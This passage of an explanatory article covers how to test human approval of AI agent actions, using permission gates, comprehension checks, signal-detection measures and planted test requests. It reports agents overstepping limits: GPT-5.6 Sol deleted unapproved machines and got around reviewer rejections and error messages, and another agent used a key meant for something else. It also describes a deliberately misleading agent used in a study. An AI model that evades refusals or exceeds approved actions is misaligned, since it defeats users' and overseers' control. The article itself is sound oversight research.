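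The user had approved deletions, but not of these machines. A gate that allowed "deleting virtual machines" for the rest of the session would have let all three deletions through. A gate that tied approval to the three approved names would have stopped Sol at the first machine not on the list and shown the user its name.

Users can also switch the gate off. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one user in the dispute, Shumer, acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer. In that mode, the user depends much more on the model's judgment, so the developer should test the model with the gate off as well as on.

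Gates and models need different tests. A gate should hold back every call to the operations on its list, and testers can check this by sending the calls directly, without involving a model. Finding the operations that never reach the gate is harder. An agent might delete a file with the file manager, a command, a script, or a key to the storage service. If testers try 20 such routes and the gate stops 19, they know which one to close, but they can't predict when a model with 95% recall will next fail.

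Evaluations should also test what the agent does after a refusal. OpenAI had Codex's automated reviewer reject an action and then watched what the agent tried next. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup. GPT-6 Astra did neither. When the obstacle was an error message or a warning instead of a reviewer, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but the results suggest that agents treat an ordinary error message as less binding than an explicit refusal. A gate should therefore return a message saying that the action needs approval, not just "access denied".

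Using both safeguards helps because each can catch some of the other's failures. If a model asks before 94% of consequential actions and a gate covers 95% of them, only 0.3% would get past both (0.06 × 0.05), assuming the failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent that keeps trying to finish a task may ignore its instructions and also look for an unusual route, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a key meant for something else. Testers can check for this by running the model and the gate together on tasks where the approved route is blocked.

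## Measuring whether the user understood

Even when an agent asks properly, a recorded approval doesn't show whether the user understood the prompt. For example, three people might approve a public link to the "Receipts 2026" folder. The first has read the prompt and doesn't mind that anyone with the link can see eleven months of receipts. The second believes that only Dana will be able to open the folder. The third hasn't read anything. The log records the same approval for all three, so the approval rate is 100%.

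Recording more of what users do doesn't solve this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but they left the mistake in place in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

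Typing speed, mouse movements, eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the people who fixed the mistake from those who missed it. But people who fixed it spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats activity as a sign of attention could therefore rate the people who missed the mistake as more attentive.

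### What each measure can be mistaken for

The most direct measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of actions reviewers should refuse but approve. Testers also need to report the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, wanted actions that reviewers approve, because a prompt that frightens people into refusing everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

Both rates depend on the testers' labels. A participant may want an action that goes beyond the task, like the call to the airport in Yan's experiment. A test of understanding should therefore use actions that break a limit the participant knows about, such as "March receipts only".

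Testers can also ask users what the action will change. After the user decides, the software hides the prompt and asks, "Who will be able to open this folder?" Asking beforehand would make people read the prompt more carefully than usual. With four answer options, someone who guesses is right 25% of the time, so if 70% of answers are correct, only about 60% of people knew the answer ((0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75).

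A correct answer also doesn't mean the user weighed the consequences. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed often approves requests without much thought because they are "in a rush to deliver something". Such a person might know that the link is public and create it anyway.

Asking people at the end of the day what they approved shows whether they could still catch a mistake in time to undo it. But people forget things they understood at the time, and they can guess what an agent probably did. Testers can estimate how much people are guessing by also asking about a few actions that never happened.

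Decision time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But a slow decision can also mean that the prompt is confusing or that the user stepped away. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took longer with the full log than with the consequence prompt and understood less. Decision time is more useful for ruling out understanding, since nobody can read a 150-word prompt in two seconds.

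Another option is to ask people how sure they are and check whether their confidence is calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The score fell from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the consequence prompt.

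The Brier score also falls when people make fewer mistakes, so this improvement may not reflect better calibration. Decisions were right 68.3% of the time with the plain prompt and 80.8% with the consequence prompt. If everyone had always stated those percentages as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.217 and 0.155. That is nearly the same improvement, without anyone getting better at knowing which of their decisions were wrong.

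A product team can count how often users later reverse what they approved. A reversal may mean that the user misunderstood the prompt, or only that they changed their mind. A low count is even harder to interpret, because users can't reverse a mistake they haven't noticed or one that nobody can undo.

People's feelings about a prompt can't replace these measures. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the others, although they blocked less overreach.

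### Separating judgment from caution

Suppose one reviewer refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 50% of harmless ones, while another refuses 50% of unsafe requests and 16% of harmless ones. Signal detection theory can show whether the first reviewer is better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones or just refuses more readily.

The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Unsafe requests seem more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary, so some harmless requests look worse than some unsafe ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and refuses every request above it.

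Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average unsafe request and the average harmless one, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to refuse, and a negative c means that they refuse readily. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

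d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests they refuse. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

For the first reviewer, d′ is 1 − 0 = 1 and c is −0.5. For the second, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 and c is 0.5. They are equally good at telling requests apart, but the first refuses more readily.

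Benk and Miller used these measures in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of them received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but they lowered the amount of evidence people needed to say a theme was present. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their evidence thresholds were no different. This task is very different from approving an agent's actions, but a "recommended" label on the approve button could plausibly have a similar effect, which might not show up in an accuracy score.

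### What the prompt experiment shows in these terms

The refusals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which compared four prompts, give the following values:

| | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Consequence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 54 of 120 | 68 of 120 | 81 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 17 of 120 |
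| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

People were better at telling harmless and unsafe requests apart with the consequence prompt than with the plain prompt, but they were also readier to refuse. They refused 45% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 76% with the consequence prompt. If sensitivity had risen to 1.77 but people had still refused only 8.3% of harmless requests, they would have refused about 65% of the unsafe ones. So roughly 20 of the 31 percentage points came from better judgment, and the other 11 came from greater caution.

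These values were calculated as if one person had made all 240 decisions with each prompt, but 20 people made 12 each. Pooling the decisions hides differences between people. For example, if two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is very reluctant to refuse (c = 1) and the other very ready to (c = −1), their pooled refusals give a d′ of only 1.28. Pooling also hides differences between scenarios, some of which were much harder than others.

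The rise in d′ of 0.52 is less certain than it looks. Even if all the decisions had been independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 1.06. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The experiment suggests that better prompts improve judgment, but it doesn't rule out that they mostly make people more cautious.

### A faster display that raised false confidence

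A design can improve results on one measure and worsen them on another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new display of what a web-browsing agent had done. It listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, contradicted or unknown, and stated the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's answers were right, using this display for some tasks and an ordinary record of the agent's steps for others. Half of the answers were wrong.

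When participants identified a wrong answer, they did so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. The new display didn't help them catch more errors, but it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One possible reason is that it repeated the agent's own claims, showing a green check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

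With 12 participants, all of these estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the difference in speed includes no effect. The study also shows how unstable d′ is in small samples. The formula doesn't work when a count is zero, so researchers adjust the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a difference of just two answers raises d′ from 1.38 with the ordinary display to 2.15 with the new one.

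### How rarely people notice that an agent misleads them

In these experiments, people knew they were supposed to look for problems. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice problems while they are busy with something else. Each of the 303 participants did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using an agent that the researchers had compromised to mislead participants. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

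Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described what was wrong. With a reminder next to each of the agent's replies, 20.0% answered "yes" or "unsure". With an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% gave one of those answers, and 17.2% correctly described what was wrong. Alerts helped more when checking was easy, as with a search result, than when it meant going through a travel itinerary.

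Participants' confidence did not predict whether they noticed something. About three quarters had said beforehand that they felt confident about spotting problems with AI. The more confident participants noticed something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the less confident.

Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than it looks. The agent was misleading in all nine tasks, and without honest tasks for comparison, we can't tell whether the alerts made people better at recognising deception or just more willing to report that something seemed odd. Because the question came at the end, some participants may have noticed a problem and forgotten it. Still, these limits are unlikely to explain why more than 90% of the first group noticed nothing.

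### Why a half-and-half test is too optimistic

A test with as many unsafe requests as harmless ones, like Hossain and colleagues', is efficient because every participant provides many useful decisions. But people behave differently when what they are looking for is rare.

Researchers have studied this most closely in visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets typically appear in half of laboratory trials but in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Across many experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Sensitivity mostly stayed the same, but people needed more evidence before they reported a target.

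*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of those images. A majority vote among several students made this worse, because most of them tended to make the same mistake. Asking a second person to approve an action may therefore help less than a team expects.

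Suppose users of the consequence prompt keep a d′ of 1.77 but, after weeks of harmless requests, refuse only 1% of harmless ones instead of 14%. With this shift in threshold, they would refuse about 29% of unsafe requests instead of 76%. They would have good reason to shift, because at the laboratory threshold they would refuse 141 harmless requests in a set of 1,000 that included only five unsafe ones.

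The size of the shift among users of agents is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Users of agents rarely get such direct feedback, but they see one approval after another turn out fine, which may have the same effect.

### Planted test prompts

A company can measure understanding in real use by occasionally showing users a request they should refuse. The software records the answer but never carries out the action, and the user learns immediately that it was a test. The company knows the right answer because it wrote the request, and users respond under normal work pressures. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was similar but used hired testers.

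The planted requests need to include subtle errors as well as obvious ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot false ratings that researchers had planted among an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a test with only glaring mistakes would make a prompt look better than it is. Some planted requests should also leave out something important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and about the same share of omissions.

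Planted tests can also change the behaviour they measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) simulated tumour screening with a few dozen volunteers. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted ones raised the share of images with a target to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets when planted ones were added, but they also raised more false alarms and did not clearly get better at telling images with targets from those without. Frequent tests could therefore make users refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

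Rare tests are better for measurement, but they probably won't keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When a task without mistakes came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of seeing a failure wears off quickly. Practice may not carry over between types of danger either. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which frequently seeing water bottles didn't help people find rare guns in luggage, so tests with fake payments may not prepare users for a risky change to file permissions.

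A test that takes 33 seconds uses only about $0.55 of a user's time at $60 an hour, but it could do much more harm by damaging the user's trust. A user who sees a fake request to wire money to a stranger may call the bank before the explanation appears, and one who has seen several fake requests may dismiss a real one as another test.

Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. A company can likewise tell users that tests happen occasionally, without saying when. Consumers should be able to choose whether to take part. Employers shouldn't use individual results to judge staff, because that would be unfair and people would protect themselves by refusing everything. Tests shouldn't appear during an emergency, when even a short interruption could do harm.

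### A small evaluation plan

To find out whether a new prompt works better than the current one, a team can run a controlled test and then check the result in real use.

The team recruits 204 people who resemble its users and randomly assigns half of them to each prompt. It shouldn't rely on its own engineers, because in the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%. Each participant reviews 40 requests. Two are unsafe, one obviously and one less so. This is still a higher share of unsafe requests than in real use, but much closer than half would be. After each of the two unsafe requests and four of the harmless ones, participants report what the action would have changed and how confident they are.

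The number of participants follows from the smallest improvement that the team wants to detect. Suppose people approve 55% of unsafe requests with the current prompt, and the team hopes to reduce this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

unsafe requests per prompt. Two decisions by one person are partly alike. If their correlation is 0.2, the team needs 20% more, which makes 204 decisions from 102 people. If each participant receives $10, as in Yan's shorter study, the test costs about $2,000.

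The team should write down its rule for passing before it collects any data. Yan couldn't claim that the three groups in his experiment completed the required actions equally well, because he hadn't decided in advance how large a difference would matter. A reasonable rule is that the new prompt passes if it meets all of these conditions:

1. People approve fewer unsafe requests than with the current prompt, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
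2. The same kind of interval rules out a drop of more than three percentage points in approvals of harmless requests.
3. Participants answer at least 80% of the questions about what would change correctly, both for unsafe requests and for harmless ones.
4. People who approve an unsafe request are no more confident on average than with the current prompt.

The second condition is realistic with this sample. If people approve about 97% of harmless requests and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the interval extends about 1.6 percentage points either way.

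For irreversible actions, the team should also set an upper limit on the unsafe approval rate. If the limit is 10%, a prompt that reduces the rate from 55% to 40% still fails, and the team needs another safeguard.

After release, the team can show one planted request to each of 93 users who have agreed to such tests. If 40% approve it, the margin of error is about ten points. If 65% approve it instead, the team should base its decisions on that figure, because it comes from people who were busy with their own work.
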